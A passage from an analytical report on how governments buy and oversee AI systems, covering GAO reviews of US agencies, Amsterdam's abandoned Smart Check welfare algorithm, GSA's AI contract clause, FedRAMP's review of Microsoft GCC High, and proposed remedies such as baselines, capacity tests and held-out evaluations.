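That was good oversight. VA had something to compare the system with, made the comparison and stopped. But its officials recorded no lessons, although VA has several other AI projects that aim to prevent suicide. A team on one of those projects could have used the comparison to decide what a new tool must do better than the old ones. Without a record, the team has to start again or may not think to compare them. So an agency can check one system and still be no better prepared for the next.

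FEMA also used AI to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Its officials noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions that looked different from the vendor's training images. They told the vendor but did not document this. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without knowing about these weaknesses.

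DHS officials said in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used either the damage tool or the planning tool. GAO did not report why FEMA stopped using them, so the decisions are not evidence that FEMA acted on the faults it had found.

None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from buying AI. OMB's 2025 memorandum on AI purchasing had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository that GSA would build. Agencies cannot do this unless staff record what they learn. Officials at all four agencies told GAO they had worked out how to buy AI on their own.

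GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to record lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. After publishing the review, GAO listed all four recommendations as open on its website. GAO changes that status only after confirming what an agency has done, so the agencies may have made changes that GAO had not yet verified.

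### A small office for a large programme

The Defense Department has more AI experience than almost any other agency, but its central oversight office has few staff. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to a separate review that GAO published in October. In the same month, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is one person for every 126 uses, and it would be one for about every 38 if all ten posts were filled.

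The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the military services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying out the rules and the central office mainly gives guidance. But a central office is also the natural place to collect what Maven's staff learned and pass it to a less experienced team. The department plans to have another part of the same organisation gather and share lessons.

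The department has also reorganised this work repeatedly. It closed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and moved the work to a chief digital and AI officer, who reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved that officer down one level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. In January 2026 a new strategy required the department to develop AI faster. GAO recommended that the AI officer address the staff shortage and asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. Maven's contracts may be improving while the department becomes less able to make the same improvements elsewhere.

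### The Small Business Administration's second fraud tool

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and supports small companies, seems to have learned from its failure to report an AI system. In 2021 it began using machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. It should have reported this system publicly but did not. Officials said this was because they had asked only the technology office about AI. In 2024 SBA introduced a form that staff across the agency could use to report AI, and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*.

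The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not publish its 2024 AI inventory, and officials could not tell GAO why because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 while it reviewed its policies. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that the post of chief information officer had changed hands several times in the early days of the second Trump administration. In February 2026, officials were still working out who should take over the inventory. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026.

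In January 2026, SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for another pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in September that the pilot was missing from the inventory and that SBA had not classed it as high-impact, the category that triggers testing and other safeguards. Managers said the pilot did not qualify, but the inspector general thought it did because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes the dispute.

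The entry may be missing because the inventory covered 2025 and SBA signed the contract in 2026. The dispute over classification matters more. Managers may have reasoned that a person would review each flag before SBA acted on it. But an agency needs to settle the classification before it relies on a system, and SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It also had no final AI strategy and had not convened its AI governance board.

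SBA expanded its work with Palantir in July, two months before the inspector general published these findings. By then it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers whom it linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud, according to Smith (2026), in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*. Some of those suspensions may not have involved the software, but the total shows how many people wrong flags could affect.

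SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include a better process for finding every use of AI in the agency. Much the same weakness in finding AI uses had left the 2021 system unreported. Five years after SBA's first AI project, using AI had not by itself improved the agency's oversight. The case is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal, who would expect an agency to lose much of what it knew once the people who knew it had gone. It is not evidence about prestige, since recovering stolen public money is a real need.

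### Amsterdam tests its own system

Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, an AI system for welfare applications, then stopped it when the results were bad. Caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help choose which applications to investigate. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

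The model gave each application a risk score using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose a type of model that is easier to understand than most, and estimated that the system would save €2.4 million a year.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city's first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. The city wanted these shares to be equal so that needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6 percent) than the non-Dutch (33.3 percent). When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a model generally cannot be equal on both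 measures, so an agency has to decide which matters more before it can say whether a system has passed.

The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The team then adjusted how much each past case counted in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the new model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

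In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

A plausible cause of the excess flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 500, 100 of them wrongly. If only 70 deserve it, the model flags 242, 186 of them wrongly. Requiring a higher score for a flag would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have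 explained why the bias had reversed.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project before the pilot, but the pilot exposed faults that their reviews had not. The project's manager admitted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, though he and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports the city's estimate that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings would have repaid that in less than three months, so the city had a financial reason to keep trying.

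Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Concern for reputation therefore helped to end the project. Amsterdam's politicians knew about the pilot, and Dutch voters remembered a scandal in which the national government, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud, so even a leader who cared only about appearances had reason to stop. An agency that buys AI to impress people may face no such pressure if nobody is watching how the AI performs.

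### How far Amsterdam's case applies to vendors

Amsterdam had built the system itself, so it did not need anyone's permission to inspect the code, change the training data or publish the results. When journalists asked for the model under public-records law, the city gave it to them and ran their tests for them on applicants' data that it could not legally share. A vendor might have refused to let the city do any of these things.

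But the city could run the most revealing test without that access. It needed only the model's outputs and its own investigators' findings to discover that the pilot was flagging too many people and the wrong people. An agency that buys such a system from a company has both, provided that it is willing to investigate the flagged cases and count the results by group. It could then detect the failure itself, though it would need the vendor's help to repair the model. Amsterdam had an advantage over most buyers partly because it owned its system and partly because it had decided in advance what would count as failure.

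The city was less careful about recording the outcome. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to most groups, as the city believed before the pilot. A summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the end of the project to the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because it gives figures and uses the city's own data, although the city could not reproduce every number exactly when it reran the analysis. An official in another city who read only the public summaries would conclude that a good system had been dropped for political reasons.

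Some learning did not happen in Amsterdam. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, said Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, but that officials were still asking what exactly they had learned.

### What separated the agencies that improved

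| Project | Further purchases or use | What the agency recorded | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Follow-on contracts for similar work | Requirements and data terms in the new contracts | Trials before large purchases, performance metrics |
| USAi (GSA) | Built on earlier AI purchases | Reusable contract terms | Tests before longer contracts |
| SoKat (VA) | Other suicide-prevention AI | No lessons | None reported |
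| Damage tool (FEMA) | Same vendor for 12 more months | No record of the faults it reported | None reported |
| Fraud detection (SBA) | A second fraud tool | No documents on its 2024 decisions | Similar gaps found in 2026 |
| Smart Check (Amsterdam) | None | Code, data and bias tests, but misleading public summaries | The city stopped using AI for this task |

Repeat purchases gave agencies a chance to improve but did not ensure that they would. FEMA, VA and SBA all had further use for what they had learned but didn't pass it on. Maven and USAi did better by writing their lessons into the contracts themselves. Contract terms may matter more than a report on lessons learned, because an official who inherits a testing clause can enforce it without knowing why it was added, but she would have to find a report and then persuade a vendor to accept its advice.

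The effect of staff continuity is harder to judge. SBA is the clearest case of damage, because after staff left, the agency could no longer explain what it had done. At Maven, continuity is a likely cause of the improvement, but GAO did not report how many of the original staff remained. Maven's size, its specialists and its importance to the military could explain the improvement just as well. Buyers can also get better contracts more easily when they already know what they want, and by the time of its follow-on contracts Maven had years of users' experience.

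The 44 contracts would allow a stronger test than the interviews. A researcher could sort each office's contracts by date and record whether each one contains measurable requirements, a right to test after award and a right to the agency's data. If these terms became more common from an office's first contract to its third, before OMB's 2025 memorandum made some of them mandatory, that would be good evidence of learning. The researcher would still need records of tests, complaints and withheld payments to know whether officials used their contractual rights.

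Agencies that learn to oversee AI may still learn too slowly. Maven's officials were still adding performance metrics more than seven years after the programme began. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop. If the staff on most of those projects had to learn for themselves what Maven's staff learned, many of the projects would be replaced or retired before their contracts included a usable test.

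## Whether contract terms and outside assessors can replace in-house expertise

One office with good lawyers can write a contract clause that agencies use in thousands of purchases, and one team of specialists can examine a product for every agency that wants to buy it. An agency that cannot hire a data scientist could then rely on its contractual rights against the vendor and on the specialists' report that the product is sound.

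Sharing assessments could save agencies a lot of time. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, spent 480 hours reviewing a single Microsoft product. If 24 agencies had each repeated that work, they would have spent 11,520 hours. A department that buys an assistant to look modern also gets the same contract clause and assessment report as one that buys it to shorten phone waits. If the clause and report were enough without in-house expertise, an agency's reason for buying would matter much less.

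### What OMB told buyers to ask for

OMB relied on contract terms in M-25-22, its April 2025 memorandum on AI purchasing. It asked agencies for mixed purchasing teams and specific requirements, and told them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also wanted vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, which might have warned GSA about the chatbot in its maintenance software. To limit lock-in, OMB asked for portable data and a handover of knowledge. For high-impact systems, agencies also need terms that let them carry out the safeguards in M-25-21.

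OMB described the results it wanted and left agencies to draft the contract terms, so two agencies could follow the memorandum and end up with very different rights. GSA then wrote a standard clause for language models, 552.239-7001. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the clause to M-25-22.

### The rights in GSA's clause

GSA issued the final version of the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation from its own regulations. A deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

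The GSA's AI contract clause covers products that handle government data and have a large language model as a material feature, such as chatbots, agents and document tools, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause would not give an agency the right to test a system like Smart Check or FEMA's damage tool, because neither is a language model.

Under the clause, the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the government may test the system as the vendor has configured it for government users. A test of the developer's general model would miss a fault in the housing assistant's instructions or in the documents it searches. FEMA had no such right to test its planning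 tool.

The vendor must report any change that materially worsens the system's performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards within seven calendar days of identifying the problem, and describe how it evaluated the change. If it updates a model on March 1 and finds on May 1 that the answers have become worse, it can report this on May 8, after tenants have had almost ten weeks of worse answers. If it never tests answers in Somali, it may not discover that they have become worse, and so may not have to report it.

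Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A reseller may be unable to offer this overlap because the model's developer decides when to retire it. The reseller then has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A reseller that took all five business days would have left its customers 54 days to prepare.

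The government may suspend use of the system at any time. If it ends an order because the vendor broke the contract, the vendor owes decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the order's value, or $225,000 on a $900,000 order. In the earlier invented example, moving 5,000 staff to a rival's system cost $1.5 million, so the vendor would pay at most 15 percent of that even if all of it counted as decommissioning. On a $1 order like those agencies placed through OneGov, the limit would be 25 cents.

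The vendor must also make best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, but a vendor that asked sensible questions and received false answers might well have met that duty. The duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a small firm runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer never sees the data and owes the agency nothing under the clause, although it may be the only company that could explain a fault.

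### Rights that need a tester

| Right | What the agency needs in order to use it | Value to an agency that cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| The clause overrides the vendor's standard terms | A contracting officer who includes it | High |
| Deletion of government data at the end, with a written record | Somebody to ask for the record | Fairly high, though the agency takes the vendor's word |
| Suspension at any time | A leader willing to stop the system | Some, but the agency has to guess when to stop |
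| Notice of harmful changes | Somebody who can tell whether the change affects the agency's work | Little |
| Access to the new model before the switch | Test questions prepared in advance | None |
| Automated tests | Test questions, a tester and time | None |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Evidence that the vendor broke the contract | Almost none |

The housing department's full test of four languages took about 300 hours of marking. A 15-day window contains at most 11 working days, so the department would need four people working full time to finish within it. Zava says that without a buyer's own set of tests the window is "just a countdown".

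The same right is much more useful to agencies that already test their models. Suppose the department has kept the 1,840 questions and the marks it gave the old model. It can put the questions to both versions and mark only the answers that have changed in substance. If one in ten has changed, one person can mark the 184 answers in about 31 hours, which is less than a week's work.

Some checking depends more on knowledge of the agency's work than on technical skill. Vendors must provide summaries of the steps a system recorded, including the sources it retrieved. GSA warns in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But a housing clerk could see from it that the assistant had retrieved last year's rent rules, and could tell without an engineer's help that the answer was out of date.

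Like OneGov, the clause should make motives easier to compare, because agencies that buy language models through GSA will increasingly have the same rights. It has been in force for less than two months, too short a time to see any pattern.

### How the clause changed between drafts

GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026 and revised it after public comments on each. The table compares the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final version.

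| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI of every kind | Products with a language model as a material feature |
| Tools that let the government run its tests | The vendor must provide them | The vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Any reasonable amount, if the vendor breached the "unbiased AI principles" | At most 25 percent of the order |
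| Political neutrality | A list of "unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

Vendors had asked for many of the changes. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the concessions GSA made in June after industry's objections included a cap on decommissioning costs, protection for trade secrets, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. An agency with no test results would struggle to write such a notice.

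PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence for the government but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's objection that duties would fall on publishers of open models who never receive government data. GSA accepted much of this argument when it limited the duties to subcontractors that handle such data.

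The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, also objected, arguing that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". That is a fair reason to relax duties concerning other companies' models, since agencies aren't protected by promises that vendors can't keep. The argument is weaker against the duty to provide testing tools, because a vendor that runs its own system usually controls how customers can access it.

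The government also gained the power to suspend a system without first showing a performance problem. In a win for digital rights campaigners, GSA dropped most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles", which they feared officials could use to impose political views on vendors.

### Procurement as policymaking

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the Berkeley scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that buying a machine-learning system often means making policy, because its design includes choices about which goal to pursue, which errors to tolerate and how certain to be before acting. If the housing assistant passes a question to a person only when it is less than 60 percent sure of its answer, that threshold determines how many tenants get a wrong answer and how many wait for a clerk. An agency that made such a choice openly would normally have to consult experts, give reasons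 and let the public object. When the choice is built into a product the agency buys, the vendor's engineers may make it without any public record of their reasons.

Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to treat these choices like other policy decisions, with expert deliberation, public participation and a record that a court can review. They also call for "contestable design", which exposes a system's important settings so that people can question and change them.

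The government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" illustrates their argument. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias, but told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Whoever writes the government's test will decide what the term means. GSA consulted the public twice on the clause, much as Mulligan and Bamberger would want, but the March draft did not require it to disclose the tests. Keeping the tests secret prevents vendors from tuning a model to them, but an agency could publish its criteria and pass mark and withhold only the questions.

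Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can ensure that government uses AI responsibly. *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Britain's reliance on them to do so, which he calls a "regulatory hallucination". To regulate by contract, a buyer has to turn a word such as "fair" into requirements, judge the vendor's evidence and enforce the terms for years. Buyers without digital skills tend to borrow the industry's own standards, so the companies shape the rules that bind them. The buyer also wants its project to go ahead, which makes it a poor judge of whether the project should. Sanchez-Graells would give that decision to an independent authority.

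People who favour contracts can reply that such an authority may take years to create, while a clause can bind a vendor next month. A standard clause also reduces the skill each agency needs, because a few capable lawyers can draft it for everybody, but someone in each agency still has to judge the evidence. Mulligan and Bamberger's view is compatible with Sanchez-Graells's here, because they also start from the observation that agencies often rely on the vendor for expertise.

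The lack of independence is harder to fix, because even a better-trained project team would be judging its own purchase. Bodies outside the project can help, as the SBA's inspector general did by challenging how managers had categorized the Palantir pilot, but they usually get involved after the agency has signed the contract.

### FedRAMP and Microsoft's GCC High

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011, when it was urging agencies to move to cloud computing. ProPublica found the language of that push nearly identical to today's language about AI. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company hires a third-party assessor, an outside firm that checks its claims against federal security standards. An agency that wants the product can then review it, and FedRAMP makes a final check so that other agencies don't have to start over.

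ProPublica reported in 2026 on the federal approval process for GCC High, a Microsoft package of email and office services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. When FedRAMP began its own review that April, its staff asked for diagrams of how Microsoft encrypts data as it moves between servers. Microsoft said producing them for the whole package was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. They never received enough detail to move on to the next service.

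Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft. She had been praised for modernising the department's technology and risked blame if hackers broke into a product FedRAMP had not approved. Justice also could not easily stop using GCC High by then. Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, says that she stands by the department's evaluation and that her hiring was unrelated to it.

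A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through two of the package's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on December 26, 2024, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it. FedRAMP attached conditions and a report warning buyers of unknown risks.

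FedRAMP's reviewers had the skill to see what was missing, and the White House had encouraged Conrad to stand firm. But agencies could use the product during the review, and many took Justice's approval as a sign that the product met the standard. By the time the reviewers finished, refusing would have had greater consequences than FedRAMP was willing to impose. An outside check of an AI system would have the same weakness if agencies could deploy the system before the check was complete.

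Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. But FedRAMP had given it a template, and reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, called the final findings "pretty damning" when a reporter read them to him. Justice officials considered the cloud better than the government's old data centres, and ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High through the gaps that worried the reviewers. Several of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, but internal memos and minutes support them.

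### Assessors paid by the vendor

Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft, yet both recommended the product. Kratos denies that it would approve something it could not fully vet. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

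FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise a paying client and had encouraged them to share doubts in confidence. These confidential reports revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed. But an agency that read only the official assessment would have seen the recommendation without the doubts. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, says assessors should state problems formally and that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

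Companies often pay for their own assessments, as they do for financial audits, and this spares each agency the cost. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that such arrangements affect honesty. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

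The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may be due as much to the rechecks as to the payment. Rechecking smoke is also easier than rechecking a cloud service whose owner controls the documents. FedRAMP can discipline assessors, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan for not pressing Microsoft hard enough. Kratos disagreed but gave some assessors more training.

Assessors also depend on what the vendor shows them. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and told others to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

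### FedRAMP after the 2025 cuts

The Department of Government Efficiency cut FedRAMP's staff and budget in 2025. The cuts came after the GCC High decision, so they cannot explain it, but they left fewer people to enforce its conditions. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, yet it is authorising new products at a record pace. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp.

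GSA says that FedRAMP has undergone significant reforms and has stronger oversight than before. In 2024, the Biden White House wanted FedRAMP to be able to analyse and validate companies' security claims. GSA now describes a narrower role, which is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. That division of labour would be sensible if agencies had staff who could interpret the information, but many do not. They then depend on the vendor's claims and on the assessor the vendor paid, a dependence that a shared programme should reduce.

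### Which checks an agency can hand over

An agency can safely delegate a check if the right result is the same for every buyer and someone independent of the vendor can repeat part of it. Standard security tests meet both conditions. Encryption protects a housing department's email the same way it protects a tax office's, if both use the same settings. GSA's repeated tests of leading models for USAi are another good candidate, because agencies can use the results to narrow a list of products or notice that an update has made a model generally worse.

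An agency cannot tell from a standard test whether a system suits its own task and data. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of English questions correctly and 80 percent of Somali ones. On a benchmark where one question in fifty is in Somali, it scores almost 97 percent. In a housing department where three questions in ten are in Somali, it gets about 92 percent right, below the department's 95 percent requirement. The benchmark score is accurate, but for a different mix of questions. A FedRAMP authorisation is even less informative here because it covers the security of the tenants' data, not the quality of the answers.

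The department could pay an outside firm to run its own test and calculate the error rate in each language. The department's employees would still have to supply the correct answers, since they know the rent rules, and decide how many wrong answers about eviction are too many. A manager would have to read the report and be willing to delay the launch.

An assessor with no conflict of interest can still miss faults that only the agency's own cases reveal. Deloitte missed such faults in Smart Check, although it was working for Amsterdam rather than a vendor. An outside firm could have designed the pilot that exposed them, but it would have needed the city's investigators to determine which applicants had done anything wrong.

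## Remedies, and how each could become another formality

Contract rights and outside reports do little for an agency that has no test of its own, nobody to run one and no leader who wants the result. Reformers have proposed ways to supply all three. Any of these remedies could become mere paperwork, because an agency can adopt a safeguard to improve its image as easily as it can buy a chatbot for that purpose.

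### A written need and a baseline before the announcement

The least demanding proposal is that an agency write one page before it speaks to the press, stating the problem, how bad it is now and what result would count as success. The housing department would write down its forty-minute phone waits and check a sample of its clerks' answers for accuracy, which it could not do after the clerks had moved to other jobs. Checking 400 recorded calls at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. If the clerks are right 88 percent of the time, an assistant would have to be right more often than that to be an improvement.

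The page mainly addresses the wish for prestige, because the director has to name a problem other than not having AI. It also gives an agency grounds to turn down a feature that a vendor adds without being asked. But it doesn't provide anyone to test the system. Amsterdam could tell that its Smart Check pilot had failed because it had written down its goals and measured how its own caseworkers performed.

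American states seem to require little of this in writing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77 percent of their provisions as boilerplate, 5.3 percent as concerned with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Low shares don't necessarily mean weak contracts, because at 2.4 percent a contract with 80 provisions would have about two on fairness and accountability, and two specific ones could be enough. But some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so an omission can last for years. The Federation wants states to adopt standard clauses that follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework.

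An official can make a written statement of need meaningless by choosing the product first and then writing the statement to match the vendor's brochure. A budget office could guard against this by releasing money only if the statement predates the solicitation and sets a numerical target that the product could fail to meet.

### A capacity test before purchase

Under a minimum-capacity test, an agency may not buy a system until it has named staff to check it, collected test data and planned how to leave the vendor. This addresses thin staffing directly and slows leaders who mainly want a launch, since they have to find testers before they have anything to announce.

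Suppose the housing department applies the test to its assistant. An analyst can give 350 hours a year and a tenancy adviser 200, or 550 in total. The table compares the first year's work for an assistant in all four languages with the work for one in English and Spanish only. Marking an answer takes ten minutes in both cases.

| Work in the first year | Four languages | Two languages |
|---|---|---|
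| Mark the full test before launch (460 answers per language) | 307 hours | 153 hours |
| Mark changed answers after three model updates (one in ten) | 92 hours | 46 hours |
| Mark a monthly sample of real conversations (25 per language) | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Read complaints and logs, meet the vendor | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Total | 749 hours | 449 hours |

The department passes the test for two languages but falls about 200 hours short for four. It also has recorded calls with checked answers only in English and Spanish, so it has nothing to test the other two languages on. It could start with two languages and spend a year collecting questions from the tenants who still phone in Somali. Or it could borrow 200 hours for the first year, because the work falls to 442 hours in the second year without the full test, but it would then have to collect the missing questions before the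 launch.

The exit plan has to explain how tenants would get answers if the department switched the assistant off on a Friday afternoon. The department fails this requirement if its plan relies on clerks whose jobs it intends to cut.

No public buyer seems to have tried the whole test, but governments have used similar approval requirements. The Dutch justice ministry has to accredit its information systems, most of which are not AI, for security. The Netherlands' court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, told parliament in its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that by July 2025 the ministry had accredited only 12 percent of the systems it considered high-risk. The minister mainly blamed a lack of staff, and the court did not look for other causes. The remaining systems presumably stayed in use while they waited, as GCC High did during its FedRAMP review. If agencies could buy systems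 before passing a capacity test, they would likewise end up using them while the test was still pending.

This remedy could also become a formality if several plans name the same analyst. An analyst with 350 hours available could be listed for 350 hours in each of three plans, a total of 1,050. Each plan would look sound on its own, so somebody outside the projects has to add up the hours.

The Federation proposes reviews that grow stricter with risk, and names San José and Colorado as models. A full test would be excessive for a chatbot that gives opening hours. One named official and a page of questions might be enough.

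### Shared evaluation teams for small agencies

A town with 8,000 residents is too small to employ a full-time AI tester. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, finds that smaller public organisations lag behind more often because they have limited capacity to organise control over the AI they use. A shared team could serve many of them. Suppose a good test for a tenants' AI assistant takes 400 hours to design and 100 hours to adapt to each city's rules. Twenty cities working separately would need 10,000 hours in total, while a shared team would need 2,400.

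A team shared among cities is a remedy for thin staffing, and partly for vendor power, because cities can press a vendor harder together than alone. It does little to curb adoption for prestige, since a leader who would rather not know can choose not to call the team.

Such teams are also easy to abolish. The United States closed 18F in 2025, and Region (2026) reports that Australia's federal government scrapped a promised AI advisory body meant to help agencies with the new systems. Agencies that use a team only occasionally have little reason to fight for its budget, so multi-year funding matters more for these teams than for a team inside one department.

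Some savings from sharing also bring risks. American states already use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without holding their own competition. The Federation warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. A shared evaluation would carry a similar risk if nineteen cities relied on a test the team had run for the twentieth. The team could reduce this risk by listing in every report what it did not test, beginning with the local rules.

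### Tests on data the vendor has not seen

Testing an AI system on the agency's own cases is the most direct remedy for the vendor's advantage in knowledge, because the agency no longer has to trust the vendor's figures. Published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, are not yet a suitable substitute when the system is an AI agent, which carries out several steps with little supervision.

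Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used research on public administration to set criteria for a suitable benchmark. It should link tasks into a whole process, use realistic data, cover work that public bodies do, and report both cost and fairness between groups. None of the roughly 1,300 papers they examined met every criterion. Only 1.9 percent reported fairness and 20.7 percent reported cost, and one paper reported both. Eight of the benchmarks covered whole processes specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

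Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and checked it against their own labels for 54 of them. The model judged 15 percent of the sample relevant to the public sector, while the human labellers judged 24 percent relevant, so the model may have missed some relevant papers. This hardly affects the main finding, because at most one paper could have met the criteria on cost and fairness, however generously relevance was judged. However, the search predates most of the benchmarks that appeared during 2026.

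The criterion about whole processes matters most in practice. An agent for the housing department might read a repair request, check the lease, book a contractor and write to the tenant. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it handles only about 81 percent of requests correctly from start to finish. A benchmark that scored the steps separately would show 95 percent accuracy, which overstates how well the agent serves tenants.

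In most purchases the vendor runs the model on its own servers, so it has the held-back questions after the first test. The department needs new questions for each test, or at least some new ones. Somebody outside the project should also keep the questions and record the pass mark before the bids arrive. Otherwise a team that wants the launch can choose easy questions, or set the pass mark at 88 percent after seeing a score of 89.

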